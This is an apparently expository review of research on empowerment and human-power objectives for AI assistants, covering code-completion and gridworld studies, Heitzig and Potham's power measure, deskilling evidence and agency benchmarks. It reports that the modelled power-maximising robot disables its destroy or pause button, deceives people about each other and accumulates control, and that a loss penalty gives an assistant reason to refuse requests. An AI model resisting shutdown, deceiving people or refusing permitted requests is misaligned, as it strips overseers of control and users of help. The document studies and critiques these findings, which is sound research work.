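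Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to a task where following habits is more useful, suggesting code as a programmer types. When the next few lines are predictable, the programmer has little influence on the program by typing them. The assistant should therefore write those lines and stop at the next real decision. To create training examples, the researchers cut programs at random points and kept the longest continuation that satisfied

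$$-\log \hat{\pi}(\text{continuation} \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta$$

Here π̂ is the probability that a language model assigns to the continuation, and η sets how predictable the continuation has to be. The method needs no ratings from programmers. When a second language model played the programmer, one small assistant trained this way had more than twice the success rate of the strongest alternative.

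Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people, in which neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. Each participant worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and for 15 minutes with each assistant. The baseline assistant was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion.

| | Empowerment assistant | Baseline |
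|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. The study is good evidence that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, at least on short competition problems. It is weaker evidence about empowerment itself, because the training rule depends only on how predictable the code is. The study also did not test whether programmers remained able to write the predictable parts themselves.

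### What happens to bystanders

All of these assistants serve one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander, whom the assistant affects but doesn't serve. Its example is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find a time to meet.

Yang and colleagues built a five-by-five gridworld with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander walk towards their own goals, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. The assistant either maximises the user's empowerment or infers the user's goal and helps with it. The bystander's empowerment plays no part in its training. Yang and colleagues define the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over the episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

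They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and trained both kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
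| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could easily be due to chance in the first two rows (*p* = 0.39 and 0.47), but is unlikely to be in the last two (*p* < 0.01 in both). Both assistants in a row faced the same layouts, so the difference must come from their objectives. An assistant that can rearrange the whole room has more ways to act on its objective than one that can barely move a box, so what the objective leaves out matters more.

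Yang and colleagues suggest why freezing had opposite effects. An assistant that infers the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, and freezing the bystander removes it. The other assistant assumes that the bystander will wander at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it has already allowed for those movements. Yang and colleagues also suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, and so is less likely to choose one that harms the bystander.

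In the worst layouts, the bystander lost influence in different ways. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. In another layout, the bystander began behind a box in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but it left the bystander there because the user's goals never appeared in that corner.

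An ordinary impact penalty would not apply to leaving the bystander in the corner, because the bystander would have been stuck there if the assistant had done nothing. Yang and colleagues count it because they compare the assistant with a random one, which sometimes moves the box by accident. Their percentages therefore combine harm with failure to help, and whether an AI has a duty to help is a separate question. The layouts are also unusual, since the program that generates them surrounds the user with boxes. Empowerment is only a rough estimate here too. It is calculated over three steps by varying the person's first move and having everyone move at random after that. The study shows that helping one person can easily reduce another's control, but not how often this would happen in a real building.

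Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, on a separate set of 110 layouts. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected significantly more reward, but the user significantly less. Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally, but found no principled way to choose the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each one can do.

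If Ben were the robot's user, his empowerment would give the robot no reason to clear the ramp, since he has 2 bits either way. The joint objective would give it one, because moving the crate from the ramp to the storeroom raises the total from 3 bits to 4.

### Control over what, and over whom

Empowerment rises with any kind of control, including control over other people. Suppose the robot gives Ana a remote lock for the library door. She can now be in any of four places with the door locked or unlocked, which makes eight states, or 3 bits. If she keeps the door locked, Ben can reach only three places and his empowerment falls to log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits. The total rises from 4 bits to about 4.6, so giving her the lock scores higher even on the joint objective. Nussbaum raises this objection to treating freedom in general as the goal, and adding up bits makes the problem worse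 because Ana's gain can outweigh Ben's loss.

Myers and colleagues say that designers must take care over whose empowerment they maximise, because power has been distributed unequally in the past. They add that reversing a single sign in the objective would produce an assistant that makes someone as powerless as possible, and that a politician might use such an assistant against opponents.

The main defence resembles the case for primary goods. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that a safe AI doesn't have to learn our values in detail, because knowledge, health, wealth and influence are useful for pursuing nearly all of them. It adds that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change, so an AI that fixed them could do great damage. A commenter replied that those values may decide whether the future is worth having. The defence also doesn't help Ben, since a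 lock on the library is useful to someone with the right goals.

### People who want to give up options

People often freely choose things that leave them with fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have far fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that obstructs their decision for that reason.

Two of the experiments produced small versions of this problem. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because the craft had more options in the air than on the ground. In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' gridworlds, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance to keep the other agent out, because the corridor offered so few choices.

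Defenders can reply that these assistants were short-sighted. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper stayed out of the way once it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later choices. A lander with limited fuel and a mission to carry out on the ground would also keep more options by landing. But a longer horizon increases the incentive to hoard resources. Commenters on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* objected that an AI trying to empower them would want them to gather resources and never spend them. The essay's author agreed that a long view favours saving over spending, and suggested matching the AI's discount rate to a person's or using learned human values for short-term matters. Learning those values would bring back much of the work that empowerment was supposed to avoid. The author also accepts that an AI empowering a narrow group of people might try to end reproduction,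 which is close to the case that worried Myers and colleagues.

The objection is weaker against an agent that only has to avoid reducing people's empowerment. If the penalty compares the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the comparison already includes a couple's decision to have a child, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. The objection still applies when people ask the agent for help. If Ana asks a booking assistant to sign her up for a course every afternoon, she will be able to go to fewer places, so the penalty gives the assistant a reason to refuse.

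A designer could exempt losses that people choose for themselves, but the assistant would then have to recognise considered choices, such as a man's decision to stop himself from sending messages when drunk. The exemption should cover only the options of the person who asks, so Ben couldn't use it to give up Ana's access to the ramp.

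## Human power as the ability to attain many possible goals

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power depends on how people are likely to act and covers everyone an AI affects, whereas empowerment measures what one person could bring about if she always picked the right action. Heitzig and Potham (2025) set out a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and rebuilt it on firmer axioms a year later in *A Fair Objective*. Of the measures proposed for AI agents so far, theirs comes closest to a capability measure that a machine could compute.

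The robot in Heitzig and Potham's framework has no task. It has models of what each action does to the world and of how each person would act if she had a given goal. It doesn't know which goals people actually have and doesn't try to guess. It uses the two models to calculate a person's chance of attaining each possible goal, then her power, then everyone's power at one moment, and then everyone's power over time. At each level, Heitzig and Potham list properties that the measure should have and prove which formulas have them.

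### One person's power

A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what she wants, such as all the states in which Ana is in the library. The list of goals has to cover every state, but is otherwise up to the designer. Ana's chance of attaining goal *g* from state *s* is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

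or 0 if the episode ends before she gets there. The average is over the next states *s′* that would follow if Ana pursued *g* in her usual imperfect way, the robot followed its own policy, and other people pursued goals of their own. If she needs three steps and never fails, *C* is γ<sub>h</sub><sup>3</sup>. Heitzig and Potham call this a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

Their axioms don't fully determine this formula. They could have added stronger ones, but thought it more honest to pick the simplest function that fits. Under one of their axioms, *C* depends only on the probabilities of what happens. If the robot always carried Ana to the library when she wanted to go, she would score as well as if she had wheeled herself there, unless her goals also specified how she arrived. Sen's process aspect of freedom is therefore easy to leave out.

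Ana's power adds up her chances over all goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so an unreliable option counts for less than its probability. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. With that value and no discounting, Ana's power in the community centre would be as follows.

| Ana's situation | Sum | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| She can reach all four places for certain | 4 | 2 |
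| She can reach two for certain | 2 | 1 |
| She can reach two for certain and two half the time | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| She is stuck in the café | 1 | 0 |
| The robot takes her to one of the four at random | 0.25 | −2 |

The last row shows how the measure differs from empowerment, which is 0 in both of the last two cases. Heitzig and Potham chose 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. Someone who fully controls which of four things happens has 2 bits, and someone who leaves it entirely to chance has −2.

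An exponent above 1 follows from the reliability preference axiom, which says that moving some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This seems right when the choice is between two certain outcomes and two coin tosses. But suppose Ana has a 60% chance of getting to the library when she wants to and a 40% chance of getting to the meeting hall. Changing these to 100% and 0% raises the sum from 0.52 to 1, so the robot would gain by making the library reliable and permanently closing the hall to her. Nussbaum would reject trading one central capability for another in this way.

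The logarithm comes from a different axiom. If two parts of a person's life don't affect each other, and her goals combine one result from each, her power in the two parts should add up. Choosing among four places gives her 2 bits of power, choosing between two radio stations gives her 1, and having both choices gives her 3. But this means that a radio with two stations would fully make up for the bit Ana loses when the robot blocks the ramp.

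The radio counts for so much because of two further axioms. Under neutrality, a person's power depends only on how many goals she can attain and how reliably, not on which goals they are. Under independence, a goal she can attain equally well in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives her more power. When each goal is either certain or impossible to attain, the result is the ranking in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem.

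### Adding up the power of different people

An assistant that serves one person can disempower a bystander, as Yang and colleagues found, so the robot needs a total for everyone. Heitzig and Potham use

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

A person's term in this sum shrinks as her power grows, so the people with the least power contribute most to the total. The parameter ξ sets how much more they contribute. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham recommended setting ξ to 1.

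| Where the crate stands | Ana's power | Ben's power | Sum | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading bay or storeroom | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1 |
| Ramp | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1/2 + 1/4 | 0.415 |

If a designer subtracted a penalty for the fall in *P* from the robot's task reward, a weight of about 0.26 per bit would be enough to make the robot use the storeroom.

Unlike a direct sum of bits, this formula doesn't let Ben's gains cancel Ana's losses one for one. With the crate on the ramp, Ana's term alone is 1/2, the same as both terms combined before. However many places Ben gained, his term would stay above zero, so the total would stay above 1/2 and *P* could never get back to 1.

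Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this for a person's last bit of choice. Suppose everyone starts with 1 bit and one person drops to 0. If *k* is at most 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1, nothing that *k* other people gain can make up for that loss. When ξ is 1, this guarantee covers the gains of only one other person. They admit that such strong inequality aversion may look extreme, but defend it on the grounds that each individual has some minimal rights.

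However, this protection is weak when many other people stand to gain, whereas a threshold in Nussbaum's sense doesn't depend on how many people would benefit from breaking it. Suppose the centre has more members, all of whom can reach four places. If blocking the ramp opened a fifth place to six of the others, their combined gain would outweigh Ana's loss of the upper floor (6 × 0.05 is more than 0.25). Eleven such gains would outweigh the loss of her last remaining choice. ξ has to be about 4.9 to rule this out for thirty members who start equal, and about 20 for a city of a million.

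The value of ξ also matters in small groups. In the earlier pallet example, leaving the pallet in front of the café gave each of the three members three places, while moving it to the ramp left Ana with two and the other two with four each. With ξ at 1, the two arrangements score the same. A higher value favours leaving the pallet at the café, and a lower one favours blocking the ramp.

The disempowerment focus axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person leave *P* unchanged. This is meant to stop the robot from giving weight to those who already have the most power, but it also means that adding anyone with less than unlimited power lowers *P*. If a third person who could reach all four places joined Ana and Ben, *P* would drop from 1 to 0.415, the same drop as when the robot blocks the ramp. The problem doesn't arise within the model because the formulas assume a fixed group of people.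 Heitzig and Potham say only that questions of population ethics are likely to come up in very large settings.

They also leave to later work the question of how much power people have over each other. The remote lock on the library door gave Ana eight options and left Ben with three. It would raise *P* from 1 to about 1.13 if ξ is 1, but lower *P* slightly if ξ is 2.

### Time, uncertainty and soft maximisation

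The robot's actual objective is long-term power, *L*, which it calculates from a discounted sum *D* that grows as people's power falls:

$$D = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma_r^{n}\, 2^{-\eta P_n} \qquad\qquad L(s) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right]$$

Here *P<sub>n</sub>* is the value of *P* at *n* steps after state *s*, γ<sub>r</sub> discounts the future, η sets the robot's aversion to uneven power over time, and ρ sets its aversion to uncertainty. The axioms also permit formulas that are neutral towards unevenness or risk, or that favour it. Heitzig and Potham chose aversion in both cases because of the incentives it gives. With η and ρ at 1, a steady *P* of 1 is better than a *P* that alternates between 2 and 0, or an even chance of 2 or 0.

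One questionable axiom about time is that only the sequence of totals matters, so the robot doesn't keep track of who had how much power on which day. If Ana has two places every day and Ben has four, the score is the same as if they took turns having two and four. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first works out each person's power over a lifetime and then combines the results across people. With ξ at 2 and η and ρ at 1, this alternative scores taking turns higher. They kept the original order because it gives a figure for everyone's current power, which the robot can use as a reward in learning, and because welfare economists more often combine people before periods.

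The robot then chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

$$2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$$

where *Q(a)* is the long-term power it expects to follow, with an adjustment for risk. If β<sub>r</sub> were infinite, it would always take the best action. Heitzig and Potham want a finite value because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a robot that maximised it without restraint might drive those to terrible levels. But softness has a price too. Suppose the robot must choose between the ramp and the storeroom, and only the immediate effect matters. With β<sub>r</sub> at 5, it would still block the ramp about 12% of the time.

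### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham worked out several consequences in small models. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as it could, but this one would stop when more options became confusing. Suppose a person's chance of picking the option she wants from a menu of *k* is

$$\frac{e^{\beta_h}}{e^{\beta_h} + k - 1}$$

where β<sub>h</sub> measures how reliably she chooses. With β<sub>h</sub> at 2, she picks correctly 60% of the time from six options and 28% of the time from twenty. Six options give her about 1.1 bits of power and twenty give her 0.65, so the robot would offer six. In general, the best number is roughly (e<sup>β<sub>h</sub></sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1). This is considerate if the estimate of β<sub>h</sub> is right. If the robot underestimates someone, perhaps because she speaks slowly or has an unfamiliar disability, it will give her fewer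 choices than she can handle.

The robot would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. Suppose someone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and γ<sub>h</sub> is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891. Asking her to confirm raises it to 0.964, even though she may have to start again after a mismatch. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, because the delay now costs more than the extra check is worth. So the robot asks once. (The 2025 paper had it ask twice, but left out the delay in the last, successful round.)

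The AI would also make binding promises about its behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. The 2025 paper describes a robot that can do task A or task B when someone presses one of two buttons. If it labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a person who never makes mistakes can get either task done, which gives her 1 bit of power. If it just does A, she has 0 bits. If the buttons do different things but have no labels, she has to guess, and her power is −1 bit. For similar reasons, the robot would tend to follow social norms, such as driving on the side of the road where people expect it.

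The results on shutdown are less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham found that the robot would usually keep its pause button working but disable its destroy button. In their model, a person can attain more goals with the robot's help than without it. A working pause button gives her one more thing she can bring about, but each pause temporarily removes the robot's help. Destroying the robot removes that help permanently.

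The robot doesn't always keep the pause button, though. In a simulation where the person could attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without, the robot disabled the button if it expected her to press it more than about one time in eleven. In the 2025 version, the robot kept the destroy button only if the person was very unlikely to press it. Even when that chance was 0.1% per step, it kept the button only if she could attain at least 92 of her 100 goals without the robot. By this reasoning, the more helpful a robot believes it is, the less willing it should be to let people get rid of it. But people who want to switch a robot off often think it is wrong about how much it helps.

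A similar calculation applies to options a person could use to harm herself. If she can attain 100 goals and asks for a pill that would put her in a permanent coma, the robot would supply it only if her chance of taking it at each step was below about one in a million.

### A key, a door and five runs

The only experiment reported for this measure is in the 2025 paper. A person in a gridworld wants to reach a green square behind a locked door that she cannot open. The robot isn't given her goal, and treats every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

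This experiment shows that a robot can find a useful sequence of actions without guessing what anyone wants, but the evidence is very limited. The experiment included only one person, so it didn't test the formula that combines people or any action that would help one person and harm another. The robot also had no task of its own that gave it a reason to get in her way.

The 2026 paper leaves experiments and methods for estimating power in large environments to a companion paper. AI Safety Camp, a three-month online research programme, listed a project led by Heitzig for early 2026 to build such agents in software. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates an agent's own empowerment from the number of skills it can carry out from a given state. An agent that maximised this estimate learned to build a house in the game Crafter. Measuring someone else's power is harder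 because the AI must also model what that person would do, so scale may be the easier problem.

### Deception and wishful thinking

Heitzig and Potham found that their robot might deceive people for the sake of those people's own power. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 3/4 chance of attaining her goal. If only one does, she has a 1/3 chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. If they have accurate beliefs about each other, one cooperates and the other takes advantage. But if the robot convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, since a 1/3 chance is better than 1/6. Each then has a 3/4 chance, and the robot's score goes up because power is more equal.

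London and Heidari would call this deception whatever its results. Heitzig and Potham are less sure that it is undesirable, since the robot does it only when doing so increases total human power. They suggest that a designer could discourage it by penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

The robot might also gain more power than it gives away. Suppose it opens a series of boxes full of switches, and only a robot can read the labels on most of the switches. It gives people the few they can use and moves on to the next box, since handing over the rest would only waste time. It ends up controlling more of the world than people do, even though they have gained power at every step. AUP would penalise the robot for this, but nothing in *L* refers to the robot's own power.

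The most general worry is about the robot's models, because it calculates everything from them. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" models that make people look more powerful than they are. If the robot wrongly assumes that Ana can squeeze past the crate, it will calculate that she loses no power when it blocks the ramp. The danger is greatest for the model of human behaviour, because an AI can check the width of a gap much more easily than it can check what Ana would do if she wanted to go upstairs. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

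### Every goal counts alike

Sen influenced Heitzig and Potham, but they don't use a list of valuable capabilities. They argue that London and Heidari's approach requires an AI that deeply understands what things mean to people, and that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. People's actual goals are no easier to use, because they change and nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour. A robot that counts *every* condition a person might want needs to know only how the world works and how people act.

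Judged by the five tests from the capability approach, this measure does much better than those based on the robot's own options.

| Test | Human power |
|---|---|
| Options belong to persons | Yes |
| Conversion factors | Yes, through the models of the world and of behaviour |
| Reason to value | No, unless someone weights the goals |
| Available together | Only if goals describe whole stretches of time |
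| Unaffected by lowered hopes | Mostly |

Conversion factors enter through both the world model and the behaviour model. The world model includes Ana's wheelchair, so a blocked ramp lowers her chances but not Ben's. The behaviour model can include what she knows, how often she makes mistakes, and what she expects from other people. If the robot cleared the ramp without telling her, she might not try to use it, and her power would hardly rise. Neither the index of primary goods nor ordinary empowerment would reflect this.

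The behaviour model also helps with adaptive preferences. It describes what Ana would do *if* she wanted to go to the library, so the robot can still calculate her power correctly after she has stopped going. Habit can distort this calculation, because in one version of the model people sometimes follow their routine whatever their goal. Suppose that after a month with the crate, the robot predicts that Ana's routine would keep her downstairs half the time even when she wanted to go up. Clearing the ramp then raises her power by only 0.32 bits instead of 1.

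If the designer describes each goal as a single place, the measure doesn't reflect Ana's inability to combine two options. If each goal is a pair of places to visit in one afternoon, the crate reduces her choices from six to one and her power from 2.58 bits to 0. Heitzig and Potham suggest a version in which every possible course of events counts as a goal, which would include such combinations.

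They propose this version for a different reason. The designer's choice of goals can distort the result, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. Taking the goals directly from the model's states avoids that choice, but somebody still has to decide how finely the model divides the world. If it divides the library into a hundred squares, the library again counts for far more than the hall.

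Even a perfect division of the world into possible goals would not show which goals people have reason to value. Being able to vote in the meeting hall counts as much as being able to sit in the post room, and being able to set fire to the building also counts. Heitzig and Potham mention that a robot could start with equal weights and adjust them as it learned what people want. This would make the measure more accurate for someone whose behaviour reflects her considered wishes, but for someone who has given up, the weights would reintroduce adaptive preferences.

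A short list would be less harmful here than they fear. A designer could give extra weight to goals that involve moving around, meeting people and taking part in decisions, and weight all other goals equally. The robot would need to recognise those few kinds of goal, but not to understand everything that matters to people.

### Keeping power from falling

A robot that maximises human power is not a low-impact agent. It has no reason to stop once it has moved the crate, and might go on to build a second ramp, fetch more keys and protect itself from being destroyed. Heitzig and Potham mention that the robot could instead treat power as a limit while it did something else, such as helping its user. They set this possibility aside and analyse only the maximiser, but one version appears in an appendix. With ρ at 1, an action is permissible if

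$$\mathbb{E}\left[2^{-L(s')}\right] \le \frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1 - \gamma_r}$$

The right-hand side is what the robot would calculate if everyone's power stayed at its present level forever. Suppose η is 1, γ<sub>r</sub> is 0.9 and the crate will stay wherever the robot puts it. The limit is then 0.5/0.1, or 5. The ramp gives 7.5, so it is forbidden, and the storeroom gives exactly 5, so it is allowed. The robot takes the crate to the storeroom however large its bonus for speed is.

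As written, this rule has the defects of a starting-state baseline. If the centre's staff decide to close the library at six, everyone's power will fall unless the robot stops them, and if it can't, it has no permissible action. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a constraint of this kind may be impossible to satisfy. An inaction baseline would remove this problem but has the difficulties described earlier.

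The rule also limits only the total, so giving six members a fifth place could still offset Ana's loss. A limit on each person's power would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop the robot from blocking the ramp and giving Ana a radio, because the bits she gained would offset the bits she lost. To prevent both, the designer would have to compare Ana's chance of attaining each goal with and without the robot's action, and count only the losses, as relative reachability does for states.

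This version would also change what the robot does about its destroy button. The maximiser disables the button because its help is worth more to people than the button is. If only losses count, the robot's later help can't make up for taking the button away. Shutting the robot down is one of the goals people could attain if it left the button alone, so disabling the button would count as a loss. A strict limit on losses would forbid this, but a weighted penalty might not, because one goal among a hundred counts for very little when all goals are weighted equally.

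## Human skills and dependence on the AI

Heitzig and Potham calculate people's power assuming that the robot will keep helping them. A rule against letting that power fall would therefore allow the robot to take over more and more of what someone does while she forgets how to do it herself, and her measured power might even rise.

### Internal and combined capabilities

Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities from combined ones. Internal capabilities are abilities a person has developed, such as reading, arguing a case or judging whether someone is telling the truth. Combined capabilities are those abilities together with the outside conditions that let her use them. Someone who argues well but lives where the police break up meetings has the internal capability for political debate but not the combined one.

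The crate on the ramp causes this kind of harm, because Ana can argue as well as ever but can't get into the hall. An AI assistant can do the reverse, weakening her skills while leaving her access intact. Suppose Ana writes letters to the housing office for her neighbours, and the centre's AI starts drafting them for her. The figures below are invented.

| Chance that a letter succeeds | With the assistant | Without it |
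|---|---|---|
| When Ana starts using it | 90% | 70% |
| A year later | 95% | 40% |

If the assistant counts as one of Ana's outside conditions, her combined capability has grown while her internal capability has shrunk. A designer who measures her options with the assistant running, whether with human power or the empowerment measures, uses only the first column and records a gain. To find the loss, the designer has to calculate the measure again with the assistant switched off and compare the result with how well Ana would write by now if she had never used it. That level could be above 70%, since she would have had another year of practice.

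Not every lost skill is worth protecting. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) don't count it as disempowerment when people who have GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. For them, a lost skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge what they value or act on their values. The example is persuasive as long as the GPS works, but a sailor whose receiver fails in mid-ocean needs the old skill, so whether the loss matters also depends on how secure the replacement is.

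### Evidence of deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that people can lose moral skills much as machinists lost their craft to automation. People develop practical judgement through practice, which automated weapons or care robots could take away, although Vallor thought technology could also strengthen moral skills. Avigail Ferdman argued in 2025 that AI deskilling is a structural problem, because people develop their capacities only in surroundings that give them opportunities to do so. If that is right, advising Ana to write an occasional letter herself won't help much once the housing office expects everyone to write as fast as an AI.

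The clearest experimental evidence comes from people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version designed to give hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without.

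In both experiments, people failed to develop a skill. The best-known evidence that people can lose a skill they already have is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI detection, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall, but it measured the right thing, how well the doctors did without AI.

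### Why serving intentions may not be enough

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that wanting to keep their skills doesn't protect people, even if an AI serves their intentions, because the AI can change what they intend. It can do this without deceiving anyone or seeking power. People with a few simple goals are easier to satisfy than people with many complicated ones, so a system that learns to win their approval may gradually simplify their goals.

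Research on the sense of agency suggests that we feel in control when the result of an action matches what we predicted. A person can use this comparison to tell whether she moved her own arm, but not who gave her the idea. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that people could lose control and still feel that they have it.

They define agency as having valuable goals to choose from, now and later, together with the means to achieve them, and they cite Sen, Nussbaum and the philosopher Philip Pettit. Their AI chooses the action with the highest total of two terms. The first is how well it expects people to judge the action, given what they intend. The second is

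$$K(a) = \sum_{i,j} U_i^j(a)\, f\big(g_{i,t+1}^{\,j}\big)$$

Here *g<sub>i</sub><sup>j</sup>* is goal *i* of person *j*, and *f* scores how much the goal contributes to her well-being and how well she can achieve it after the action. *U* is 1 if that score has not fallen and ζ if it has. Mitelut and colleagues added ζ so that big gains on some goals could not make up for the complete loss of others.

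As written, the formula doesn't do this. Suppose each of Ana's four places scores 1, and the robot blocks the ramp but improves the café and the post room until they score 2 each. The library and the hall now score 0, and multiplying 0 by ζ still gives 0, so the total is 4 before and after. Subtracting a penalty for each fall in *f* would solve the problem. The formula also doesn't specify whether "can achieve" means with or without the AI's help, so it would not reflect Ana's fading skill at writing letters unless the designer settled that too.

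Mitelut and colleagues illustrate their argument with simulations. In the first, a person chose at random among four actions that gave a reward of 1 every time, 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time, or 100 one time in a hundred, so all four had the same average reward. But an AI that learned the actions' values by watching ranked them best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively. In another simulation, the person's valuations of four equally good actions drifted at random over 10,000 steps, and she kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever action it thought she valued most and raised her valuation of it by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. She ended up choosing the recommended action almost every time. Limiting how far the AI could shift any valuation prevented this, a result the researchers call trivial.

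Random influences partly cancel out, but the AI's nudges keep favouring whichever option is already ahead. The simulation shows that a very small bias is enough if it reinforces itself. The researchers built the nudge into the simulation, so it doesn't show that real assistants have such a bias.

One objection is that "cure cancer" or "clean the room" already implies "and leave people in charge". Mitelut and colleagues answer that agency has to be a separate and primary goal. Their point about changing intentions supports this, since an unstated wish protects nobody if the AI can alter it. They concede a second objection, that no system could work out how each action affects everyone's future goals. They suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. That would make the problem manageable, but the Declaration doesn't mention skills such as writing a good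 letter.

A third objection is that trading agency for safety may be natural, as when single cells joined into bodies. Mitelut and colleagues ask in reply who would have the authority to accept such a trade for everyone, and whether handing over nearly all control could ever be safe.

### What deployed assistants do

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours they expected to support human agency. One model wrote 500 simulated requests for each behaviour, and another scored every answer by starting at 10 and deducting points for listed faults.

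| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoids steering the user away from unusual values | 42.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourages learning | 33.5% |
| Keeps social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asks clarifying questions | 24.2% |

The learning tests are the most directly relevant to skill. In one, a statistics student asks why a measure of fit keeps falling as she adds variables, and wants the model to guide her without explaining it directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment with random variables and scored 10, while Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored 0. Most models usually gave a detailed explanation and then stated the answer, despite her request.

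More capable models were not consistently better. The newest ones asked far more clarifying questions, but Claude models' scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% in the 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% in the next. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. These models are all old now, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. The tests cover a single exchange each, and they measure the model's behavior, not what the user can do afterwards. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

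Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without showing researchers the raw text. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. At the severe level, the potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with under 1% of those on software.

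Some people asked the AI for every word of their romantic messages, sent what it wrote and came back for the next line. Others consulted it before almost everything they did, asking questions such as "should I shower or eat first". In 0.018% of conversations, someone showed signs of having already acted against their own values, such as regret at having sent a message that "wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the AI.

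In one study, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. A developer who trains a model on such ratings may therefore reward dependence. The study can't show whether anyone lost a skill, because it analysed single conversations and defined disempowerment by what happens to people rather than by what they can still do.

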